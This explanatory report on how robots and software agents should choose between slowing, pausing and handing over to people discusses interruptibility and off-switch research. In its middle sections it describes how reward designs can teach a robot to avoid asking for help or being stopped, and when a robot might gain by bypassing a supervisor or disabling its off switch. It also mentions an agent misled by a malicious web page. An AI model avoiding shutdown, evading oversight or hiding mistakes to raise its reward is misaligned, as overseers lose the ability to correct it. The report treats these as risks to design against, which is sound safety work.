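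Rimawi attributes the failed weighted-sum run to long training on dark images. This is plausible, but in the game-based run the person sorted a similar share of objects in the dark and the robot recovered. With one run per policy, the difference could also be due to chance or to which objects the person labelled.

Wrong answers can do lasting damage too. If an operator mistakes a brown part for a red one in poor light, one part goes into the wrong box, but a model that learns from that answer may misplace other brown parts later. An hour of tired work could therefore cost more than the output lost during that hour.

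A sensible solution is to store the answers without immediately updating the model in use. If the technician replaces the lamp within a few minutes, the model is unchanged and the robot can resume. If the outage continues, engineers can train a copy of the model on the stored answers and some bright examples, then test it on both dim and bright images before using it. The stored answers will still be useful if the lamp fails again.

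The issue doesn't arise for many robots because their models don't learn during use. According to *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), most vision-language-action models learn a fixed set of skills once and are then deployed without further updates. A frozen model like this forgets nothing between the failure and the repair. Help doesn't change it either, as Sandia's formula assumes.

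A frozen model never gets better at sorting in the dark, so every outage needs as much help as the last. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* considers such models poorly suited to places where objects, instructions and layouts keep changing. Freezing the model may still be the better choice on a line that always sorts the same three parts. However, freezing does not prevent confident mistakes, so the random checks are still necessary.

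### When a price becomes an incentive

An analyst uses Sandia's weight α to compare responses. Changing α may change the recommendation, but it doesn't change the plant. By contrast, when a robot learns from rewards, anything that lowers its reward when it gets help can teach it to avoid help.

CORAL's Q-learning policy has no explicit penalty for asking, but its reward has a similar effect. The reward is the product of recent confidence values divided by the number of values. It shrinks while the robot keeps asking and resets once the robot sorts an object alone. The table shows the rewards for three objects in a row if the robot keeps asking and its confidence stays the same.

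| Confidence | First object | Second object | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.405 | 0.243 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

At a confidence of 0.6, a robot that sorts all three objects alone gets 0.6 for each, or 1.8 in total. A robot that asks about all three gets 0.85. These values don't depend on whether any of the objects end up in the right box.

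Asking can still increase the total reward in the long run if the answers make the model more confident. Suppose one answer raises the model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.65 and the robot then sorts alone. The reward for the next object is 0.6 × 0.65 / 2 = 0.195, which is 0.405 less than if the robot had not asked. Each later object adds 0.05 more than it would have, so it takes nine of them to make up the loss, or more if the software discounts later rewards. The software's description of the current state also omits the model's confidence, which makes it harder to link the later gains to the earlier question.

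The robot rarely asked for help in the dark under Q-learning. One would expect this from such a reward, but the policy had little time to learn during that run, so the reward's design is a stronger reason for concern than the robot's behavior.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

A robot could similarly learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the person still wants the boxes brought in.

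Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning can have this property, while a similar method called Sarsa does not. This is because Q-learning values the next step using the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, even when an interruption forces it.

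Suppose a robot can choose between a job with a reward of 0.9 per step and no interruptions, and a job with a reward of 1 per step that people may interrupt. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the jobs are worth 1.8 and 2. If a person interrupts the second job at least half the time, forcing a move with no reward, its value falls below 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and picks the first job, whereas Q-learning still values the second at 2. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a small change to Sarsa's update solves this problem.

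The proof for Q-learning has demanding assumptions:

- The reward correctly describes the task.
- The robot's world has a finite number of states, and the robot can get from any state to any other.
- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.
- After somebody presses the button, the robot sometimes carries on anyway, though the chance of this shrinks towards zero.

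The last assumption, that the robot sometimes ignores the stop button, keeps the robot exploring but is unacceptable for a safety-rated stop. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the robot ignores the button at step t is a constant divided by the logarithm of t. If the constant is 1, the robot ignores 14% of presses at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. A smaller constant lowers these figures, but the robot explores less. The proof may not cover a stop that always works, but that doesn't necessarily mean the robot will learn to avoid being stopped.

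The result also doesn't solve the problem with CORAL's reward, because asking for help is one of the robot's own actions, not an interruption imposed on it. If the reward makes asking unattractive, Q-learning is supposed to learn to ask less. In addition, CORAL's disruptions last for about a hundred objects, whereas the proof concerns behavior after unlimited learning.

One lesson from the paper is that if the stop button halts the arm while it is moving a part, the software should record a forced stop rather than a chosen movement that earned no reward. Otherwise, even Q-learning may treat the interruption as part of the task and learn to avoid the movement.

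### When does a robot gain by letting a person decide?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how good a possible action is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is provably never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person will allow good actions and block bad ones. The robot therefore gains from leaving its off switch alone.

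Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and switching off 0. The table compares a fairly unsure robot with a more confident one.

| Robot's estimate that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect decision | Highest price at which waiting pays | Human error rate at which free waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |

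In the original game, asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking subtracts 2, the unsure robot still waits, but the confident one acts at once. This is fine if its confidence is justified. But if the action is really bad 30% of the time, acting at once yields 1 on average, while waiting yields 7 − 2 = 5. Overconfidence is therefore especially harmful when asking reduces the payoff, because the robot skips the question that would have exposed its mistake.

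Human error also weakens the case for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive if the person tends to allow better actions. If the person's decisions are unrelated to the action's value, s is zero and waiting has no benefit.

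An operator on the sorting line who can see the part would probably meet this condition, but a remote supervisor looking at the same dark image the model receives might not. In that case, a robot that correctly followed the game would have a reason to bypass the supervisor, so the result doesn't guarantee that uncertain robots will always accept human control.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs or human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. But a robot's designers would still have to estimate those statistics correctly.

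Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their game covers a single decision in which the person is the only source of information. If the robot could learn about the action another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. They also warn against simply making robots more uncertain, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. CORAL makes a long series of decisions and learns from some of them, so neither proof applies to it.

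The best available fix for the incentive problem is to reward correctly sorted parts, no matter who sorts them, and to limit requests for human help through a rule separate from the reward. Without this rule, the robot would ask too often, because the person is usually more accurate. The rule still has to allow extra requests during a disruption. The random checks should continue whatever the robot chooses. This arrangement makes it harder for the robot to increase its reward by hiding its mistakes.

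If training taught a robot to avoid asking for help, it will keep doing so in the factory, even after the model is frozen. Before freezing the model, engineers should switch off the lamp and compare how often the robot puts parts in the wrong box with how often it asks for help.

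## What rule should choose between slowing, pausing and handing over?

A robot with an accurate detector and a well-designed reward still needs a rule for choosing its response. The rule can add everything up as a single cost, apply limits on harm before comparing costs, or assign a set response to each predefined condition.

### A single weighted cost

Sandia's resilience cost and CORAL's weighted sum put every consequence on one scale. The argument for this is strong because no other rule has a lower average cost if the analyst has the right probabilities and prices. A weighted cost also gives an answer when every option is bad, and lets people see exactly what they disagree about, such as the value of the operator's time.

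Using a single cost also prevents waste. A factory with separate safety limits might give up 10,000 parts to remove a tiny risk that breaches one limit, while ignoring a larger risk that stays within another. If it measured all harm on the same scale, it would deal with the larger risk first.

But the result is reliable only if the prices are, and many people would refuse to put a price on an injury to a worker's hand, even if they would put one on a lost part. CORAL's score leaves out injuries and misplaced objects, which amounts to giving them zero weight.

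### Why a limit on injury differs from a price

Suppose that running in degraded mode adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury per outage, and the factory counts an injury as equal to losing one million parts. The expected loss from injury is then 10 parts. If degraded mode saves 8 parts compared with pausing, the robot pauses. If the parts are for an urgent order and count double, the savings are worth 16, so the robot keeps running in degraded mode. The worker faces the same risk from degraded mode either way and gets none of the extra value. A limit of one injury per million outages would rule out degraded mode in both cases.

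If harm is given a price, a large enough saving can justify any risk. A limit on risk prevents this, which is the best reason to consider harm first and cost second. The required separation distance between a robot and a person already works this way. Applying a limit also takes less information than applying a price, because the engineer only has to show that the risk is below a certain level, not estimate it exactly or agree on what an injury is worth.

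However, all risks below a limit count as equal. If one option has a risk of 0.9 in a million and another 0.1 in a million, a limit of one in a million gives no reason to prefer the safer one. Designers can solve this by also penalizing the risk that remains.

Limits need a time period too. A plant with 100 cells and 1,000 outages a year in each could meet the limit of one in a million per outage and still expect an injury every ten years. It would take about three million outages without an injury to be 95% confident of such a low rate, so the evidence has to come mostly from testing and analysing the stop system. Every option may breach the limit, so the designer also needs a second rule, such as choosing the least harmful option.

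### Fixed conditions and fixed responses

The simplest rules tie a condition directly to a response, such as stopping when a person enters the protective field. These rules are fast, workers can learn them, engineers can test each one, and nobody has to estimate costs during an emergency. OpenAI uses such rules for AI models in training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

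The main difficulty is that several conditions can hold at once. Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009), in *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, propose raising a robot's autonomy when its operator is busy and lowering it when the robot can no longer do the task. They argue that the robot must be able to change its own level because a busy operator may not be able to. But if the lamp fails while the operator is clearing a jam, the first rule would raise autonomy and the second would lower it. The designer needs another rule for this combination, such as pausing the robot. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so it is easy to miss one.

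### RobResilience: when should an attacked robot halt?

Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, used a simulation of the PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot, to test a rule based on logical conditions. Simulated attackers interfered with its wheels, arms and grippers while it drove to a target or fetched a water bottle.

The software labels each device as unnecessary, important or essential for the current task or for another goal the robot must preserve. An intrusion detector estimates how likely it is that an attacker has compromised each device. The software treats a device as compromised once this estimate reaches a threshold, which is meant to be lower for essential devices. It then checks three conditions:

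- Disruption is tolerable if no compromised device is essential.
- Degradation is tolerable if a performance score is at or above a minimum. The minimum is higher if an essential device is among those compromised.
- Mitigation is feasible if dealing with some of the compromised devices would make both disruption and degradation tolerable.

The robot continues if disruption and degradation are both tolerable. If either is intolerable, it applies a mitigation, such as isolating a device or switching to an equivalent one. If no mitigation would work, it halts or goes to a safe state.

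The performance score is

score = e^−(a × number of essential devices compromised + b × number of others compromised)

where a and b set how much each device lowers the score. In most scenarios, the minimum was 0.8 with an essential device compromised and 0.72 otherwise.

| Scenario | Devices attacked | Mitigation | Performance score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both arms, b = 0.04 | None | 0.93 | Done |
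| 2a | Both arms, b = 0.20 | None | 0.67 | Halted |
| 2b | Both arms, b = 0.20 | Available | 0.67, then 0.81 | Done |
| 3a | Left wheels | None | Not reported | Halted |
| 3b | Left wheels, or six devices | Available | Not reported | Done or halted |
| 3c | Left wheels | None | 0.86 | Halted |
| 4a | Left wheels, then left arm | None | 0.7 | Halted |
| 4b | Left wheels, then left arm | Available | 0.7, then above 0.8 | Done |

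With mitigation, the robot finished its task in scenarios 2 and 4 instead of halting. In 4b, it finished only 1.8 seconds late. For 3b, Imrell and colleagues' summary table lists six devices and a halt, but their text describes an attack on the left wheels, four recoveries and a completed task.

Scenarios 1 and 2a used the same attack on the same devices, but the robot finished in 1 and halted in 2a because the researchers chose a different value of b. Neither arm was essential for driving to the target, so the halt in 2a may have been unnecessary. The score also ignores what the attacker does to a device, so wheels that turn slowly lower the score as much as wheels that don't turn at all.

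In 3c, the score stayed above the minimum, but the robot still counted as halted because the left wheels were essential and nothing could restore them. A weighted cost might have favoured continuing. Halting is easier to justify when an attacker may be controlling the wheels, because the next command could be worse than the last.

A halt in these results can come long after the attack. In 3a, the attack came at about 5 seconds and the task ended at about 103 seconds. The software also records a task as halted if the robot finishes it while the conditions for resilience are not met. A robot near people would need a separate stop system that acts within a fraction of a second.

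Some of the printed settings are inconsistent. Scenarios 3a and 3b have a = 0.4 and a minimum score of 0.99. Losing one essential device would lower the score to 0.67, well below the minimum, yet Imrell and colleagues class the degradation as tolerable. The eight scenarios are supposed to cover every possible combination, but if the settings are correct, none of them tests mitigation when an essential device is compromised and performance is still acceptable.

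The experiments show that the software mostly follows its definitions, but they do not show that these definitions lead to good decisions. Imrell and colleagues assumed that the detector caught every attack and that every mitigation worked. They included no human operator, so the robot could not hand over control. On the sorting line, the lamp would be essential, and the robot would halt unless it had a spare. A designer could add hand sorting as a mitigation, but the conditions include no costs, so the rule would treat it the same whether it took one minute of the operator's time or twenty.

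### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller without proving that all its actions are safe. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a monitor lets the complex controller act only while a simple, verified controller could still prevent harm. If one more step could make that impossible, the simple controller takes over.

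Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a fixed post, it can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The arm needs 0.125 metres to stop. At 0.3 metres from the post, the monitor can allow another step, which leaves 0.2 metres. A further step would leave only 0.1 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the simple controller brakes at 0.2 metres and the arm stops 0.075 metres from the post. However badly the learned controller plans, the arm won't hit the post as long as that controller can't exceed the assumed speed.

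A person is harder to protect than a post because people move. The monitor needs an assumed maximum speed for an approaching person, and sensors that still work when the sorting camera fails. The engineer has to verify the simple controller with the heaviest load and worn brakes, and make sure it has a safe state to reach. Braking alone is not enough to reach one if the robot balances on two legs.

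A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco. Its perception software misread the situation, and the car began to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but not with a person under the car. A simple controller therefore needs correct information about the conditions that make its action dangerous.

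Runtime assurance also does nothing about parts in the wrong box, because they don't breach a safety boundary. It can enforce the harm limit while another rule chooses between slowing, pausing and handing over.

### The twenty-minute cell when the worker is late

The earlier example of a 20-minute outage assumed the operator could start sorting at once. Under that assumption, at α = 1, handover costs 45 units, pausing for repair costs 58 and degraded mode costs 62. Each unit is one lost part or one minute of someone's time.

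Suppose 5 of the 25 parts lost in a handover are lost while the operator gets started, and the operator then sorts 5 parts a minute, one below the target. If the robot stands still until the operator arrives, each minute of waiting loses another 5 parts but saves a minute of the operator's time. A wait of w minutes therefore makes the cost

handover cost = 45 + 4w

Handover and pausing cost the same when 45 + 4w = 58, which gives an operator wait, w, of 3.25 minutes. If the operator takes longer than that, pausing for repair is cheapest. The rule should use the average wait, not the usual one. If the operator comes at once half the time and after 8 minutes otherwise, handover costs 61 on average, so pausing is slightly cheaper at 58.

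The technician can also be late. Pausing loses 6 parts for each minute before the repair starts, so if the delay exceeds 40 seconds, pausing loses more parts than degraded mode.

| Operator arrives after | Technician arrives after | Handover | Pause | Degraded mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 45 | 58 | 62 |
| 3.25 minutes | 0 minutes | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| 5 minutes | 0 minutes | 65 | 58 | 62 |
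| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 85 | 70 | 62 |

In the last row, degraded mode has the lowest cost. But suppose engineers have tested the failure detector only on bright images. Nobody then knows how many dangerous or wrong movements it would miss in the dark, so there is no evidence that degraded mode meets the harm limit. With degraded mode excluded, the robot pauses at a cost of 70, which is 8 units more than degraded mode in this outage.

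The exclusion matters more if the robot could otherwise work at half speed while it waits for the operator. The handover cost would then be 45 + 1.1w, and waiting would be worthwhile for almost 12 minutes instead of 3.25. With a 5-minute wait, the cost would be 50.5, or 7.5 less than pausing with the technician already there. A plant manager can multiply that saving by the expected number of outages and compare the result with the cost of testing the detector in the dark.

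### A candidate procedure

The procedure below combines the rules and evidence above. Its parts are familiar, but no experiment has tested them together. A separate safety-rated stop system runs throughout and can override every step.

1. Discard every option that breaches a harm limit or has no evidence for the current conditions. If none remains, choose the least harmful one.
2. Check who is available, when they can start, and whether they have the information, skill and authority to help.
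3. Compare the costs of the remaining options, including waiting time and any remaining risk.
4. Stay in the chosen mode for a minimum time, unless another mode becomes necessary for safety.
5. Require evidence that the cause has gone, or that the robot can work safely despite it, before returning to normal operation.

The order of the first three steps ensures that an option over the harm limit is rejected, however little it costs. Zieba and colleagues' distinction between a robot's skill and its capacity helps in the second step. A robot has the skill to sort if it has the necessary software and equipment, but it may lack the capacity to sort in the dark. Similarly, an operator who is good at sorting has no capacity to help while clearing a jam.

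The minimum time in each mode prevents rapid switching. Suppose the operator's expected arrival keeps changing between 3 and 3.5 minutes. Handover then costs 57 or 59, sometimes less than pausing and sometimes more. If the robot switched every minute and lost 2 parts each time, it would lose almost 40 parts over 20 minutes to save one unit at a time. With a 5-minute minimum, it could switch at most three times and lose 6 parts. But if a person approaches, the robot must slow down or stop immediately, however recently it changed modes.

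A paused robot makes no mistakes to detect, so a lack of alarms is poor evidence that it is ready to restart. On the sorting line, better evidence would be a normal light-sensor reading and correct sorting of a set of test parts. The 59-part check described earlier would take about ten minutes. The robot could sort those parts at normal speed into a temporary box, so little output would be lost.

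Zieba and colleagues also give a formula that can help to evaluate a restart or a handover:

recovery rate = errors that the person or robot corrects / all errors they make

Suppose the robot puts 20 parts in the wrong box and the operator misplaces another 5. If together they correct 20 of these 25 errors, the recovery rate is 80%. Unlike CORAL's autonomy measure, this rate falls when confident mistakes go uncorrected, but someone has to check a sample to find them.

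### Three tests of the procedure

When the lamp fails, a light sensor alerts the software even if the sorting model's confidence stays high. There is no evidence that the detector works in dark scenes, so the first step rules out degraded mode. If the operator is 2 minutes away, handover has a cost of 53, which is lower than the cost of pausing. If the operator is 10 minutes away and the technician is 2 minutes away, the robot pauses.

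However, the best response may be missing from the list. If both people are free at once and don't get in each other's way, the operator can sort by hand during the 8-minute repair. The operator loses 13 parts and spends 8 minutes, and the technician spends 10, for a total of 31, well below the 45 for a handover alone. The procedure can find such combinations only if the designer includes them in the list.

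Suppose the arm is holding a heavy part in the air when its vacuum pump fails, and the remaining vacuum will hold the part for three minutes. Cutting the power could drop the part at once. A handover that requires someone to reach under the part is also too dangerous. Holding still is safe only while the vacuum lasts. The robot should warn people away and lower the part with a simple, tested movement as soon as the space below is clear.

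The first step almost entirely decides this case. Comparing lost output would add nothing, and the vacuum would run out before a 5-minute minimum in the holding position ended. A pause can therefore have a deadline, which the software has to know before it chooses to pause. If somebody is trapped below the part, every option may breach the limit, so the designer must work out the least harmful response in advance.

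A fleet-wide outage is the hardest test for the rule. Suppose a power fault puts out the lamps in thirty cells, and four workers are available to sort by hand. If each cell acts on its own, all thirty may request a handover as if a worker were immediately available. Four cells get a worker, at a cost of 45 each, while the other 26 stand idle for 20 minutes and lose 120 parts each, for a total cost of 3,300.

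An electrician could instead restore power to all the lamps in 10 minutes. A single cell that waited would lose 60 parts and use 10 minutes of labour, a total of 70, so a comparison for that cell alone would favour a worker. The whole fleet would lose 1,800 parts but use the same 10 minutes of labour, a total of 1,810. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole fleet, so that the electrician's time is counted only once. A central system also has to allocate the workers. Otherwise, the cells may all switch to another option when a queue forms, then all switch back when it clears.

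The harm limit also has to cover the whole fleet. Pausing is usually safe for a robot in a factory cell, but hundreds of stopped robotaxis can delay ambulances, as happened in San Francisco.

### What carries over to software agents

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as editing files or placing orders. It can't injure anyone by dropping a heavy part, but stopping it halfway through a task can be just as awkward as stopping a robot.

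A pause is useful only if the agent can resume. HexDocs' *AgentSessionManager.Concurrency.ControlOperations*, the documentation for a software library for managing agents, distinguishes between interrupting an agent, cancelling permanently, pausing and resuming. Pausing and resuming require specific support, so a developer can't assume that they will work with every agent.

To resume properly, the agent needs a saved record of its instructions, the steps it has finished and any approvals it has received. This record can become outdated: if an agent pauses overnight while ordering parts, the price may have changed by morning or someone else may have placed the order. The record can also preserve the original problem. If a malicious web page has misled the agent, resuming from the latest record keeps the bad instruction. Engineers then need a copy saved before the agent was misled, just as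 a technician might restore a copy of the sorting model saved before it learned in the dark.

Stopping a software agent halfway through an action is like stopping a robot with a load in the air. Suppose an agent is moving 100 parts from one warehouse's records to another's. If it stops after subtracting them from the first but before adding them to the second, the parts are missing from both. Developers can prevent this by grouping the steps so that either both take effect or neither does. The agent can't take back an email it has sent, so any approval has to come first.

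A stop command also needs confirmation that it worked. *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API* (Jha, 2025) describes a job for an OpenAI model that the service listed as cancelled, then as completed a few minutes later. This is one user's report, but it is a good reason to check that an agent's actions have stopped, not just that its status has changed.

OpenAI has built a faster and more dependable stop for its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job. The output also stops if the central system itself goes down, much as some robot brakes engage when the power fails. But an agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions in those 35 seconds, which don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it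 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's August rules require an immediate pause if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes. Agents that can do serious damage in that half hour need an automatic stop or narrower permissions.

Restarting can take far longer than stopping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes an 11-day pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company had found a gap in the controls meant to keep a model off the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and complete further tests in which people tried to break the system's defences. These conditions are a good example of requiring evidence before a restart. If a company counted only the 35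 seconds as the time lost to a stop, it would greatly underestimate the time lost to a false alarm that led to a similar investigation.

A restart can also be gradual. Fortune reported that after its earlier two-week pause in August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold. This resembles degraded mode, except that OpenAI reduced the scope of its work rather than the speed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, missing evidence is itself a reason to pause, just as it rules out degraded mode in the cell with the untested detector.

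Agents that pause for approval also share a limited number of reviewers. If thirty agents hit the same broken tool, they can fill the review queue with thirty versions of one question. As with the robots, grouping these requests and sending one answer to all the agents would help. Reviewers also need to see what each agent has changed, because an agent that misunderstood its task may describe its work incorrectly.

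*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared how groups of language-model agents and groups of people managed a shared resource during disruptions, using a game about harvesting apples. Apples grow back faster when more remain on a tree, and a tree disappears if someone takes its last apple. In every round, a bot harvested too much. One to three times a round, the researchers also removed apples at random from trees that had more than one, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removal.

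The groups of people kept high resilience scores even in the hardest rounds, while the agents' scores fell sharply as the disruptions got worse. Being able to talk helped the people only slightly. Exchanging messages helped the agents much more, but they still did worse than the people overall. The people also left more apples and trees. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people avoided taking the last apples, while the agents tended to use them up.

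The score compares apples, trees, equality and access to food with what they would be without the added disruption. But the researchers used the same baseline for all groups, so a group that always harvests more carefully can score higher without recovering any better. Their printed formula also multiplies a total over a period by the length of that period, so it would not give the intended score of 1 when a disruption has no effect. They may have meant to use an average.

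The agents ran on GPT-4, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and they received a text description of the scene while people saw it on a screen. The results are therefore weak evidence of how current agents would compare with people. The benefit of communication is more likely to carry over to current agents. A team could test this by giving agents a shared list of open review requests, then breaking a tool they all use and measuring how many duplicate requests reach the reviewers.
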